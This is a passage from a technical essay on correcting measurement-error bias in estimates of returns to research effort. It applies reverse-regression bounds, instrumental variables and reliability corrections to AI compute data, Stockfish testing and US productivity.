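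Whitfill and Wu argue that if the baseline were correct, adding training compute shouldn't change the coefficient on prices. This would be a useful test if the data were accurate. But training compute appears on both sides of the regression, and controlling for its trend also removes much of the real variation in prices, so the coefficient could change a great deal even if the baseline were correct.

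Whitfill and Wu tried to remove other biases by using local wages for skilled workers as an instrument for the price ratio. This gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.77 for the baseline and 0.13 for the near-frontier version. The baseline estimate rose only slightly, which suggests that noisy prices cause little attenuation, provided that local wages are unrelated to the errors. But the method does not correct for noise in training compute. Whitfill and Wu also simulated errors in all their variables, which raised the standard errors to 0.66 and 0.42. The larger standard errors account for uncertainty in the data but do not correct any bias in the estimates.

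### The undercount of research compute

A critic of the study objected that its compute figures were far too low. The figures imply that OpenAI used about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations for research in 2024, which would have cost around $30 million. OpenAI is known to have spent at least $1 billion on research compute that year, more than 30 times as much.

Whitfill and Wu replied that an undercount need not bias σ. If true research compute is q times the measured amount, the baseline regression becomes

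log(measured research compute / headcount) = constant − log q + σ log(wage / compute price)

A constant q changes only the intercept. If q differs between laboratories but stays the same over time, each laboratory's separate constant absorbs the difference. Random variation in q from year to year makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. The reply is therefore correct as long as q is unrelated to the price ratio. Whitfill and Wu accepted that the discrepancy should still make people less certain of their results.

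The one-third ratio could account for most of the gap. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 90% share for experiments at OpenAI in 2024, which implies a ratio of nine to one, 27 times the ratio in the 2025 study. Multiplying $30 million by 27 gives about $800 million. They also cite similar ratios for Chinese companies and the developers of the OLMo 3 models. This suggests that the undercount is fairly uniform across recent projects, but it doesn't show that the undercount was the same in 2016.

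A changing undercount would bias the baseline estimate of σ. If q rose by 1% for each 1% rise in the price ratio, the true σ would be 3.58 rather than 2.58. An underestimate seems more likely than an overestimate, because laboratories have become more secretive about their models and may have shifted compute toward experiments. The true σ would be below 1 only if q fell by more than 1.58% for each 1% rise in the price ratio.

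The near-frontier version is more vulnerable because the data hold the number of near-frontier experiments constant, when that number would have changed if the ratio of research compute to training compute did. Whitfill and Wu warned that this could make the version badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the study's findings inconclusive. They propose that laboratories give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, which would measure substitution between the two without relying on wages, chip prices or the one-third ratio.

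## Bounds from reverse regression

An analyst who doesn't know how noisy a proxy is can still bound the effect of random error on the estimate of λ by running the regression in both directions. If the error is classical, regressing progress on the proxy gives a slope that is too small, while regressing the proxy on progress and inverting the result gives a slope that is too large. The true λ lies between the two.

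### The two slopes

Start again with one explanatory variable, so that y = c + λx + e and the proxy is w = x + u. The direct slope tends to λR, where R is the reliability of the proxy. The reverse regression treats the proxy as the outcome. Its slope is the covariance of w and y divided by the variance of y, and inverting this gives

λ + var(e) / (λ var(x))

If λ is positive, this is greater than λ, because progress also varies for reasons other than effort. The proxy's errors don't appear in the formula, since noise in an outcome causes no bias.

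The direct slope equals the true λ if the proxy is perfect, and the inverted slope equals it if only effort makes progress vary. In the four-period example of attenuation, progress equalled effort, so the true λ was 1, but the direct slope was 0.5. Regressing the proxy on progress gives a slope of 1, so the inverted slope is also 1, the true λ.

The analyst doesn't even need to run the second regression. Multiplying the direct slope by the reverse slope gives R², the share of the variation in progress that the fitted line explains, so

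upper bound = direct slope / R²

A direct slope of 0.5 with an R² of 0.4, for example, puts λ between 0.5 and 1.25.

Frisch (1934), in *Statistical Confluence Analysis by Means of Complete Regression Systems*, derived these limits for two variables that both contain errors. When both variables are measured in standard deviations, the true slope lies between their correlation and its reciprocal. Erickson (1993), in *Restricting Regression Slopes in the Errors-in-Variables Model by Bounding the Error Correlation*, credits the result to Gini in 1921. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a textbook, remarks that most books on measurement error cover the lower bound, but that the upper bound is much less well known. According to Erickson, economists rarely use the interval because it is often too wide to be useful. For example, if the correlation is 0.1, the slope in standard deviations can be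 anything from 0.1 to 10.

### The bounds for Stockfish

When the regression also includes log A, the same argument applies to what remains of progress and the proxy after removing the part that log A explains. The upper bound is then the estimated λ divided by the partial R², the share of the remaining variation in progress that the remaining variation in the proxy explains. Each possible value of λ implies a value of β:

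β = estimated β + (λ − estimated λ)(g_I/g_A)

This is the earlier formula for the bias in β, rearranged. For Stockfish it gives the line β = 0.31 + 0.42λ.

The partial R² is a least-squares statistic. Erdil and colleagues used maximum likelihood, but two of their results imply rough values for it. Their likelihood ratio test of whether effort matters gave a p-value of 0.004, which corresponds to a test statistic of about 8.3. With 255 observations, a least-squares regression with that statistic would have a partial R² of 1 − e^(−8.3/255), or 0.03. The second result is their estimate of λ, which is 5.0 times its bootstrap standard error. The usual conversion, 5.0²/(5.0² + 252), gives a partial R² of 0.09.

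| Basis for the partial R² | Partial R² | Upper bound on λ | β at that λ | Upper bound on r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p-value | 0.032 | 12.3 | 5.4 | 2.3 |
| Standard error | 0.089 | 4.4 | 2.2 | 2.0 |

These calculations are rough and unpublished. The two methods would give nearly the same result in an ordinary regression, so the threefold gap between them suggests that the least-squares formula is only a rough approximation for this model.

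The lower bound on r is the published estimate of 0.83. The Stockfish data alone therefore can't show whether r is above or below 1, even if every assumption behind the bounds holds. The whole interval would lie below 1 only if the partial R² were at least 0.73, meaning that short-run changes in testing explained nearly three quarters of the short-run variation in progress.

The uncertainty about the partial R² makes little difference to r, because β rises along with λ. r can't exceed the growth ratio of 2.4, however large λ becomes. The reverse regression gives an upper bound only slightly below that limit, so the regression estimate and the growth ratio alone would give nearly the same interval.

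Sampling error widens the range further. A 95% interval around the published estimate reaches down to about 0.53.

Longer periods between observations might narrow the bounds. Stockfish gained only about 3 Elo points from one observation to the next, so luck and rating errors probably account for much of the variation in its measured progress. Quarterly averages would smooth out some of that luck, which would lower the upper bound, and short-lived errors in the test counts, which would raise the lower bound. But they would leave only about 40 observations, which would increase the sampling error of both bounds.

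### Limiting λ to at most 1

Outside knowledge about λ can give a tighter upper bound on r than the reverse regression does. One common assumption is that λ is at most 1, because doubling the number of researchers can at best double the rate of progress, and will do less if they duplicate each other's work. For Stockfish, a λ of 1 implies a β of 0.73, which lowers the upper bound on r to about 1.37, though this calculation is also rough. The assumption also rules out very noisy test counts, since a partial reliability below 0.39 would push the corrected λ above 1.

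That still leaves r = 1 well inside the interval. Ruling out r above 1 would require a limit of 0.54 on λ, which is much harder to defend from general principles.

Even the limit of 1 is disputable. The average elasticity of 0.2 in Sequeira and Neves's survey supports it, but Chan and colleagues use a λ of 1.40 in their model, and each researcher could become more productive as the number of researchers grows if they specialise or share tools. With a limit of 1.4, the upper bound on r is 1.56.

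The data sometimes contradict such a restriction. *Consistent Sets of Estimates for Restricted Regressions with Errors in All Variables* (Klepper and Stapleton, 1987) shows that if a restriction is false and the analyst allows only a little measurement error, no set of coefficients will satisfy all the conditions. A direct estimate of λ reliably above 1 would be evidence against the restriction, because classical error in effort only lowers the estimate. The Stockfish estimate of 0.39 is too far below 1 to be a real test. The estimate for American productivity is 1.33, but its standard error of 0.82 makes it weak evidence.

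### Errors in several variables

The bounds so far assume that software efficiency contains no error. Frisch had worked on the case of several variables but didn't think the results were ready to publish. *Linear Models Based on Noisy Data and the Frisch Scheme* (Ning, Georgiou and colleagues, 2013) recounts that Tjalling Koopmans recognised the crucial condition in 1937 and Olav Reiersøl later proved it. *Consistent Sets of Estimates for Regressions with Errors in All Variables* (Leamer and Klepper, 1984) works out what the condition means for regression coefficients.

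Their method takes each variable in turn as the outcome, regresses it on all the others, and solves each fitted equation for the original outcome. The Jones law has three variables (the growth rate, log A and log I), so it yields three pairs of λ and β. Suppose the errors are unrelated to one another and to the true variables. If the regressions agree on the sign of every coefficient, the true pair lies inside the triangle whose corners are the three estimates. If they disagree on any sign, the possible coefficients are unbounded.

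Stockfish appears to be in the bounded case. If we treat the published standard errors as least-squares results, they imply a correlation of about 0.5 between log A and log effort, which is enough to calculate the corners roughly.

| Outcome in the regression | λ | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Effort | 4.4 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Level of software | 1.8 | 2.8 | 0.64 |

Allowing unlimited error in software efficiency lowers the bottom of the range for r from 0.83 to 0.64. But the last row could be true only if the typical error in Stockfish's ratings were well over 100 Elo points, which is implausible. For this engine, the bounds that treat A as exact are more sensible.

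Reverse regression may give no bounds in fields where effort and software rise together more closely. Noise in one variable shifts part of its estimated effect to any variable correlated with it, and when the two are nearly identical, a little noise can reverse the sign of a coefficient. In an invented example, λ is 1, β is 1.5, and log A and log I have the same variance, so progress is slowing. If the true series have a correlation of 0.8, the estimated λ turns negative only when the noise in log A has 1.8 times the variance of log A itself. If the correlation is 0.99, noise with 4% of that variance is enough. The three regressions then give coefficients with different signs, and λ and β could take any value.

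American productivity and research are close to this situation. Their correlation of 0.974 could come from two perfectly correlated true series if noise made up 2.6% of the variance of each. The fitted λ is positive, but a few of the resamples that Erdil and colleagues drew gave a negative one, so even the sign pattern that makes the bounds finite is uncertain. Frisch wrote the 1934 study largely to warn about such data. Points along a line can't determine a plane, but if random errors scatter them slightly, a regression will still produce definite-looking coefficients, a problem Frisch called "fictitious determinateness".

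The feedback parameter is less fragile than its components, λ and β. When both become very large along the line that fits the data, their ratio approaches the growth ratio, as it does for Stockfish.

### Ceilings on noise and on fit

When the regressions disagree, Leamer and Klepper use information about how serious the errors can be to restore finite bounds. Bekker, Kapteyn and Wansbeek (1985) describe two forms of this information in *Consistent sets of estimates for regressions with correlated or uncorrelated measurement errors*. The analyst can state the highest R² that the regression could reach if every explanatory variable were measured accurately. If that isn't enough, the analyst can put a ceiling on the variance of each error. If the ceilings are low enough to rule out perfect correlation among the true variables, the possible coefficients lie inside an ellipsoid.

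Bekker and colleagues applied this to a survey of how much income households thought they needed. They allowed for errors of up to 15% of a standard deviation in family size and income, 35% in the households' own judgements, and 40% in averages for their social group. They also extended the method to correlated errors. The Jones regression needs this extension because an error in A affects both the level of software and the growth rate calculated from it.

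For Stockfish, where effort is the main source of error, a ceiling on fit works through a simple relationship:

observed partial R² = κ × attainable partial R²

The attainable partial R² is the partial R² the analyst would find with a perfect measure of effort. An upper limit on it therefore sets a minimum for κ and a maximum for λ. The table again uses rough calculations to compare several restrictions.

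| Restriction | Upper bound on λ | Upper bound on r |
|---|---|---|
| None (partial R² of 0.09) | 4.4 | 2.0 |
| Perfectly measured effort would explain at most 30% of the remaining variation | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| λ is at most 1 | 1.0 | 1.37 |
| At most half of the proxy's remaining variation is noise | 0.78 | 1.23 |

The first row assumes that luck plays no part in progress, which is hard to believe of an engine whose largest gain came from a method developed for shogi. A ceiling well below 100% is clearly reasonable, and if the partial R² is 0.09, a ceiling as low as 12% would put r below 1. If the partial R² is 0.03, r could be as high as 2.0 with a ceiling of 30%, and the ceiling would have to be about 4% to keep r below 1. Justifying any of these figures would take a separate study of the test counts or of how much luck affects progress.

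### When the assumptions fail

The bounds depend most heavily on the assumption that errors in the proxy are unrelated to the other causes of progress. Erickson calculated that if the two are negatively correlated, the true λ still lies between the direct and inverted slopes. If the correlation could be positive, the interval widens, and the bounds disappear once the analyst can't rule out a correlation as large as the partial correlation between progress and the proxy. For Stockfish that partial correlation is about 0.3, or 0.18 if the smaller partial R² is right.

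With the larger figure, allowing a correlation of up to 0.2 widens the range for λ only slightly, from 0.39–4.4 to 0.34–5.0. Allowing up to 0.3 removes every limit on λ. A correlation that high is possible if each success prompts a burst of small follow-up tests that inflate the count but take little extra effort.

Errors can also depend on effort itself. If a 10% rise in effort always produces an 8% rise in the proxy, apart from noise, the bounds enclose λ/0.8 instead of λ, and both limits on r are 25% too high. Araujo and Possebom (2025), in *Potato Potahto in the FAO-GAEZ Productivity Measures?*, studied a United Nations model that economists often use to estimate how well crops would grow in each place. Between two versions of the model, the area of China suitable for potatoes rose by 700%. Some of the model's measures have fixed upper and lower limits, so their errors must depend on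 the true value. For example, a place at the top of the scale can't have a positive error. Araujo and Possebom derived bounds from the two versions without assuming classical error, and found that the potato's effect on population might be substantially smaller than an influential study had reported. The usual correction for random error would have made the estimate larger.

Drift error moves both limits on r in the same direction, and the upper limit moves further. If the number of Stockfish tests grew by 23% a year but true effort grew by only 18%, because the average test became less ambitious, the lower limit on r would be 0.89 and the upper limit would be between 2.5 and 2.8. The mistake could not be detected from the regression, because log A absorbs the drift almost completely when both series grow steadily.

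The bounds also assume that effort doesn't respond to how promising the research looks. If it does, they enclose λ + φ, where φ is the strength of the response, and the analyst has to subtract φ from both ends to bound λ. With the earlier illustrative φ of 0.145, the lower bound on λ falls to 0.25 and the lower bound on r to 0.59. The upper bound on r hardly changes because it is already close to the growth ratio. Reverse regression therefore protects less against overestimating r than against underestimating it.

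Finally, the equation must have the right form, though some mistakes do limited harm. For example, an analyst who drops periods without progress, because zero has no logarithm, keeps low-effort periods only when they were lucky, which flattens the direct slope. The reverse regression is largely unaffected if the data are roughly normal, because progress is its explanatory variable, and selecting observations by an explanatory variable doesn't bias a slope. The interval for λ therefore becomes wider but still contains the true value.

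A mistake in the scale of A is more serious. If doubling Stockfish's speed added 80 Elo points instead of 99, the lower bound on r would be 1.02 and the upper bound would be between 2.5 and 2.8. The whole interval would lie above 1, even though the data on effort hadn't changed.

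## Using a second measure of effort as an instrument

Reverse regression leaves a wide range for λ because an analyst with only one proxy cannot separate real changes in effort from measurement error. A second proxy for the same effort, used as what economists call an instrument, can narrow that range to a single value. If the errors in the two proxies are unrelated, only true effort makes them rise and fall together, so the analyst can estimate λ from the variation they share.

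### How two noisy measures recover λ

Leave log A aside at first, and let the two proxies be w₁ = x + u₁ and w₂ = x + u₂. The errors u₁ and u₂ are unrelated to each other, to effort and to the other causes of progress. Then

cov(y, w₂) = λ var(x)

cov(w₁, w₂) = var(x)

so cov(y, w₂) / cov(w₁, w₂) equals λ. Least squares divides by var(w₁) instead, which contains noise as well as effort.

Adding a second proxy to the four-period example of attenuation shows the difference. The second proxy is also 1 too high or 1 too low, but in different periods.

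| Period | True effort (x) | Progress (y) | First proxy (w₁) | Second proxy (w₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Regressing progress on either proxy alone gives a slope of 0.5. Using the second proxy as an instrument for the first gives the true λ of 1, which is the covariance of progress with the second proxy (1) divided by the covariance of the two proxies (1).

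The Jones law needs one more step, because the level of software also affects progress. The analyst regresses progress and both proxies on log A, keeps the part of each that log A can't explain, and takes the same ratio of covariances. To find β, the analyst then subtracts λw₁ from progress:

y − λw₁ = c − βa + e − λu₁

Since u₁ and e are unrelated to log A, regressing the left side on log A gives a slope of −β. In the earlier invented example of slowing progress, λ and β were both 1, but least squares gave 0.5 and 0.75. Using a second proxy with independent errors would give 1 for both in a large sample.

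The two proxies have to meet different conditions. The first proxy has to move one for one with effort, but the instrument can respond weakly, because its response appears in both covariances and cancels. If papers rise by only 8% when effort rises by 10%, for example, using them as the first proxy gives λ/0.8 instead of λ. The instrument's errors must also be unrelated to other causes of progress, a condition the first proxy's errors don't have to meet. Breakthroughs inflate paper counts more than staff counts, so staff counts make a better instrument for papers than papers do for staff counts.

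### Twins who report each other's schooling

In the best-known use of the method, Ashenfelter and Krueger (1994), in *Estimates of the Economic Returns to Schooling from a New Sample*, compared the wages of identical twins who had spent different numbers of years in school. According to Education Week's *Column One* (1992), 298 twins were interviewed for the study at the annual Twins Day Festival.

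Twins share their genes and usually their upbringing, so comparing them removes most of what makes some families both better educated and better paid. But most twins also have similar schooling, so a few misreported years make up much of the recorded difference between them, just as small errors dominate a research series once the trend is removed. Ashenfelter and Krueger therefore collected more than one measure of each person's schooling, including the other twin's report, and used one measure as the instrument for another.

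A twin who exaggerates their own schooling might exaggerate their sibling's too. That error cancels out if the analyst calculates the gap in schooling from one twin's reports about both of them, and uses the gap calculated from the other twin's reports as the instrument.

After the correction, each extra year of schooling raised wages by 12% to 16%. Ashenfelter and Krueger concluded that measurement error had biased the estimated return downward, and found no sign that differences in ability had biased it upward.

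Later studies produced smaller estimates. *Income, schooling, and ability* found an average return of 9% in a sample of about 700 twins. *Returns to Education*, by Bonjour, Cherkas and colleagues, also used the other twin's report and found a return of about 7.7% for British women. These differences could reflect the samples as much as the method, but they are a reason not to take the first corrected estimate from a small sample very literally.

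*Biases in Twin Estimates of the Return to Schooling* (1994) raised an objection that applies directly to research effort. If the more able twin tends to stay in school longer, the correction makes the ability bias worse. Noise had been shrinking the whole estimate, including the part due to ability, and the instrument restores both parts. In the Jones law, if effort responds to how promising the research looks with strength φ, then

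least-squares estimate = κ(λ + φ)

instrumental variables estimate = λ + φ

In the earlier Stockfish illustration, the two biases cancel and the published λ of 0.39 is correct. Using a perfect second measure of testing effort as an instrument would raise the estimate to 0.54.

In *Double Trouble*, Bound and Solon thought this was more than a theoretical worry, because differences in birth weight between twins are correlated with differences in schooling and IQ. They still found the estimates useful, since someone who believes the remaining bias is upward can treat a twin estimate as an upper bound. The same reasoning works for research if people tend to join promising fields and the two proxies have independent errors.

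Bound and Solon also suspected that errors in reported schooling might be related to true schooling, which would break the requirement that the first measure move one for one with true schooling. Light and Flores-Lagunes (2006) fitted several models of the errors to data on twins and other siblings, and found that versions of classical error fitted about as well as more flexible ones. I'd guess that classical error would fit research proxies less well.

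With two proxies, a researcher must also choose which to use as the instrument. Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv (2019), in *Experimenting with Measurement Error*, use both. They stack two copies of the data, using the second measure as the instrument for the first in one copy and reversing the roles in the other, and estimate a single coefficient from both copies in one regression. When they applied their techniques to repeated surveys of Caltech students, whose answers affected their pay, the results of three classic experiments changed substantially.

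For research effort, the stacked regression would need a separate coefficient on log A for each copy, because two proxies rarely grow at the same rate. Pooling the copies would also be a mistake when only one proxy can serve as the instrument, as with staff and papers. Estimating λ both ways is still a useful check. If the estimates are far apart in a large sample, at least one assumption is wrong.

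### When the errors are related

If the proxies share some of their errors, the covariance between them contains more than effort. The estimate tends to

λ × var(v) / (var(v) + cov(u₁, u₂))

where v is the part of true effort that log A can't explain. Suppose v has a variance of 1, each proxy's error also has a variance of 1, and the errors have a covariance of 0.5. The instrument then recovers λ/1.5, or two thirds of λ, compared with half for least squares.

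The same amount of shared error biases the estimate more when the proxies are noisier. The table gives the fraction of λ that the instrument recovers when both proxies have the same partial reliability.

| Correlation between the errors | κ = 0.5 | κ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1.11 | 1.67 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| 1 (same as least squares) | 0.50 | 0.20 |

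When the errors in the two measures are positively correlated, the estimate is still too low but closer to the truth than the least squares estimate. An analyst who is confident that the errors aren't negatively correlated can use it in place of the direct slope as the lower bound on λ.

**Author and paper counts** are the easiest pair to obtain and probably the worst. Both come from OpenAlex and depend on the same subject labels, so a mislabeled paper causes errors in both. Both also omit research that companies don't publish. Using one count as an instrument for the other removes only the errors specific to one of them, such as those from counting students who help with a single paper. If the errors in the two counts have a correlation of 0.8, the second count corrects almost nothing.

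Staff counts and spending work better as a pair if they come from separate records, such as a professional network for staff and audited accounts for spending. Outsiders without access to the accounts may estimate spending as headcount times typical pay, which puts any headcount error in both series. Company-wide totals also share an error, because both include salespeople and lawyers.

**Staff and compute.** Staff and compute records are often unrelated, which is attractive, but they measure different inputs. If compute has its own effect on progress, using it as an instrument for staff attributes that effect to staff. In the earlier invented example, the true coefficients are 0.2 for labour and 0.4 for compute, so raising both by one percent speeds up progress by 0.6%. With β known, using compute as the instrument for staff gives 0.93 and using staff as the instrument for compute gives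 0.53, neither of which is the labour coefficient of 0.2.

A proxy's own past values can serve as the instrument if effort persists over time and the proxy's errors do not. Last year's headcount fails as an instrument for this year's because headcount errors persist. Stockfish's test counts are more promising, provided the analyst uses raw counts rather than 30-day averages. Two 30-day averages taken two weeks apart share 16 days, so their errors would have a correlation of about 0.53 even if daily errors were independent. Past effort must also affect progress only through present effort, which is doubtful if research takes months to produce results.

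Another possible pair is published authors and laboratory staff. When a professor leaves a university for a company that publishes little, the author count eventually falls and the staff count rises, though total effort may not have changed. These moves make the errors in the two counts negatively related, so the instrument overstates λ.

Using one proxy as an instrument for another does not correct drift error, whichever pair of proxies is used. A steady drift in the instrument is harmless, because log A absorbs it, but a drift of d log points a year in the first proxy adds λd/g_A to the estimate of β. In the earlier example, growth in other staff lowered the estimate of r from about 1.27 to 1.07. Adding a perfect instrument to the regression on headcount would leave the estimate at 1.07. If the two proxies grow at different rates, at least one of them is drifting, but the instrument does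 not show which.

### Why short series defeat the method

Even with independent errors, the method works only if the two proxies are clearly correlated after controlling for log A. The usual check is to regress the first proxy on the instrument and log A, then compute the F-statistic for the instrument. By a common rule of thumb, an F below 10 indicates a weak instrument.

If both proxies have a partial reliability of κ and their errors are independent, their partial correlation is also κ. This table shows roughly what first-stage F-statistic to expect.

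| κ in both proxies | 10 annual points | 48 monthly points | 255 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 10.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 15 | 84 |
| 0.8 | 12 | 80 | 448 |

The value of 0.2 comes from the earlier example of a laboratory series with a strong trend. With ten annual points, the F of 0.3 is too low to be useful, since even a completely unrelated instrument would average an F of 1.4 by chance. Reaching an F of 10 takes about 255 points, the length of the Stockfish record. The 48 monthly points would cover December 2022 to November 2026, but neighbouring months resemble each other, so they would contain less information than the table assumes.

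A weak instrument makes the estimate unstable because cov(w₁, w₂) is in the denominator. With ten points and a κ of 0.2, the sample covariance would be negative about 30% of the time, which flips the sign of the estimate. When the covariance is close to zero, the estimate can be enormous. A weak instrument also pulls typical estimates toward the least-squares value. In a rough calculation that assumes effort explains little of the variation in progress, the median estimate would be about 0.4λ with ten points and almost exactly λ with 255.

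Ordinary standard errors can hide these problems, and the Anderson–Rubin test is more reliable. For each candidate value of λ, the analyst subtracts λw₁ from progress and checks whether the instrument still predicts the remainder. The confidence interval consists of the values of λ for which it does not. With ten points, the interval is unbounded unless F is above 5.6.

A high F doesn't make a pair safe, though, because shared errors can produce one. If κ is 0.2 and the errors have a correlation of 0.8, ten annual points give an F of about 17, well above the threshold, but the estimate tends to 0.24λ.

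Dong and Millimet (2023, *Embrace the Noise*) note that instrumental variables estimates are also biased, even though they converge on the true value as the sample grows, and argue that ignoring measurement error in a control variable is sometimes fine. With ten years of data on AI laboratories, I don't think either method gives a usable estimate of λ, because least squares would be stable but far too low, and the instrument could give almost any value.

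Even with a strong instrument, the correction raises the estimate of λ and its standard error by about the same factor when effort explains only a small part of progress. It therefore corrects the size of the estimate but doesn't make it easier to reject λ = 0, the minimum test that Erdil and colleagues set for a proxy.

Stockfish is the obvious place to try the method. Erdil and colleagues found no instrument there to correct for effort responding to progress, but a second measure of effort is a weaker requirement. The number of developers who submit tests each fortnight is one candidate, because a burst of small tests from the same people would raise the test count without changing the number of developers. If both measures had a κ of 0.73 and independent errors, F would be nearly 290.

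### Figures that laboratories could publish

For AI, better records would help more than longer ones. Ten annual points are enough to pass the rule of thumb at a κ of 0.8, but more than 240 are needed at 0.2.

Cunningham and colleagues list figures that they think companies could feasibly share:

- staff numbers, split by seniority and between researchers and engineers
- spending on experimental compute, by research area and over time
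- spending on compute that runs AI models for research, by area and over time
- total annual research spending, with a price index that the company constructs itself
- the training compute of models released since 2024

The staff split and the price index would be the most useful for reducing drift error, which no instrument can remove. For the instrument, the analyst needs two records that different people keep for different purposes. A laboratory could publish its research payroll and, from its computing cluster logs, the number of employees who start training runs each month. A clerical mistake in one would rarely appear in the other. Neither record would include work that AI agents do without a person, so the laboratory would have to report that separately.

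Voluntary publication may not be enough. Chan and colleagues describe current reporting as incomplete and uneven, and want policymakers to consider requiring standardised reports to governments and outside auditors. These would include how research spending is split among people, experiments and AI labour. Reporting to an auditor would partly answer the objection that such figures reveal a company's strategy to rivals. The reports also need standard definitions, because a company that changes who counts as a researcher halfway through the series introduces the kind of error the data were supposed to remove.

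### Assigning research budgets at random

As a more direct solution, Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much software progress each achieves. The experimenter knows the assigned budget exactly, so there is no attenuation. The assignment also can't depend on how promising a project looks, so φ is zero. If teams don't use exactly what they receive, the assigned budget can serve as the instrument for measured use, and the experimenter can make that instrument as strong as funding allows.

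Random assignment of both compute and staff would also estimate their separate effects, including the labour coefficient.

Cunningham and colleagues concede that such experiments are expensive. As a rough calculation, suppose the logarithm of a team's rate of progress has a standard deviation of 0.5, and half the teams get twice as much compute as the rest. If the compute elasticity is 0.5, about 66 teams would give an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% level. If it is 0.17, close to what Besiroglu and colleagues estimated for computer vision, the experiment would need about 570 teams. Giving the favoured teams ten times the compute instead of twice as much would reduce that to about 50, but only if the elasticity stays the same over such a wide range.

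Few laboratories could spare that many human teams. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour instead, which would make hundreds of small teams feasible and would also measure the returns to the kind of labour that the feedback loop multiplies. But the agents would mostly work on small, easily checked problems, where the returns may differ from those on the problems that slow the development of a leading model.

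Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that testing whether an innovation works at the largest scale takes a training run at that scale, which very few organisations can afford. They suggest testing how well methods from small runs carry over to large ones. If the methods carry over well, cheap experiments would be much more informative.

Teams in the same company also share their findings. If a team with a small budget can copy what a well-funded one discovers, the measured difference between them is too small. But an experiment on a few teams can also overstate λ, because it misses duplicated work across the field. Randomising whole research areas within a company, and changing the allocation every quarter, would capture more of both effects. Twenty areas over two years would give 160 observations, though they would not be fully independent.

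An accident could also approximate an experiment. If a security problem forced a laboratory to take chips away from one group of projects, the cut would be unrelated to how promising their research looked. One such episode would be too little to estimate λ precisely, but a record of many might be enough.

An experiment of this kind estimates λ but not β. A similar experiment for β would ask some teams to improve old software and others to improve new software, but the teams with the old software would already know most of the later discoveries. For Stockfish, a good estimate of λ would also determine β, because every pair of values that fits the record satisfies β = 0.31 + 0.42λ. For a field in steady growth, r equals g_A/g_I whatever the value of λ, so the estimate of r would still be only as good as the measured growth of effort. The experiment would, however, improve forecasts of how fast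 progress in that field accelerates.

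## Correcting estimates with a known or estimated reliability

An analyst who already knows how noisy a proxy is doesn't need an instrument. Random error multiplies the estimate of λ by the partial reliability κ, so dividing the estimate by κ removes this bias. Nearly all the difficulty lies in finding a credible value of κ.

### Dividing by κ

The correction has two lines:

corrected λ = estimated λ / κ

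corrected β = estimated β + (corrected λ − estimated λ)(g_I/g_A)

The second line keeps the equation's fit to the trend in progress.

Dividing an estimate by κ also divides its standard error by κ, so this correction, like using an instrument, does not strengthen the evidence that effort matters. For Stockfish, the illustrative κ of 0.73 raises the estimate of λ from 0.39 to 0.54 and its standard error from 0.079 to 0.108.

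The correction increases the standard error of the feedback parameter r less, from 0.15 to about 0.16 if the growth ratio is exact, because part of the corrected value comes from that ratio. Tadepalli derives a 95% interval of 0.53 to 1.12 from the published standard error. The correction would move this interval to roughly 0.69 to 1.32.

These figures treat κ as a known constant. If κ had a standard error of 0.1, the standard error of λ would be about 0.13 instead of 0.108.

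### Estimating κ from two proxies

Two proxies with independent errors agree only because both follow true effort, so their agreement is a measure of reliability. If both move one for one with effort, the partial reliability of the first is

κ₁ = cov(w₁, w₂) / var(w₁)

where both terms use only the variation that log A can't explain. The raw series would agree mostly because of their shared trend.

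Putting this κ₁ into the correction gives cov(y, w₁)/cov(w₁, w₂), the same estimate as using the first proxy as an instrument for the second. Estimating κ from the data already in the regression therefore adds nothing to the instrumental-variables estimate. The correction is useful when κ comes from other data, such as a few years in which a company's audited records overlap with outsiders' estimates.

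Shared errors make the proxies agree more closely, which inflates the estimated κ. If author and paper counts both have a true κ of 0.5 and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the estimated κ would be 0.9. Dividing by 0.9 would raise the estimate only from 0.5λ to 0.56λ.

More proxies help to expose related errors. With three, κ₁ equals ρ₁₂ρ₁₃/ρ₂₃, where each ρ is the partial correlation between two of the proxies. The proxies also no longer have to respond one for one to effort. With four, the analyst can calculate κ₁ in three ways. If the results differ widely in a large sample, some of the errors are probably related.

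Small samples also make the correction imprecise. If ten annual observations give a partial correlation of 0.5, its 95% interval runs from about −0.25 to 0.87. With 255 observations, the interval narrows to 0.40 to 0.59, but the correction could still multiply λ by anything from 1.7 to 2.5.

Stockfish has one proxy, but an analyst could split it by adding up the Fishtest counts for odd and even days separately. The agreement between the two halves, adjusted for each containing only half the tests, would give only an upper limit on κ, because a month of unusually small tests would inflate both counts.

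### When effort and software rise together

Reliability in levels (R) is easier to judge than κ, since an analyst may have some idea of how accurate a researcher count is. But when the proxy and log A are closely correlated, tiny differences in R produce large differences in κ. This happens in the American productivity data, where the correlation is 0.974. The table applies the correction to Erdil and colleagues' estimates as an illustration.

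| Assumed R | κ | λ multiplied by | Corrected λ (standard error) | Corrected r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.33 (0.82) | 0.245 |
| 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.65 (1.02) | 0.250 |
| 0.98 | 0.61 | 1.64 | 2.18 (1.34) | 0.256 |
| 0.97 | 0.42 | 2.41 | 3.20 (1.97) | 0.261 |
| 0.96 | 0.22 | 4.53 | 6.03 (3.72) | 0.267 |

Nobody can tell a reliability of 0.99 from one of 0.96 by thinking about how statisticians count researchers. Even rounding the correlation matters, since the last multiplier would be 3.1 if the correlation were 0.970 instead of 0.974.

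For Stockfish, where the correlation is roughly 0.5, lowering R from 0.99 to 0.96 raises the multiplier only from 1.01 to 1.06. The correction is therefore usable for Stockfish but nearly useless for λ in the American data. As before, r hardly changes.

### Deming regression

Deming regression fits a line when both variables contain errors. Clinical chemists use it to compare two instruments that test the same blood samples. Least squares puts all the scatter in the outcome, while Deming regression divides it between the two variables according to the ratio of their error variances:

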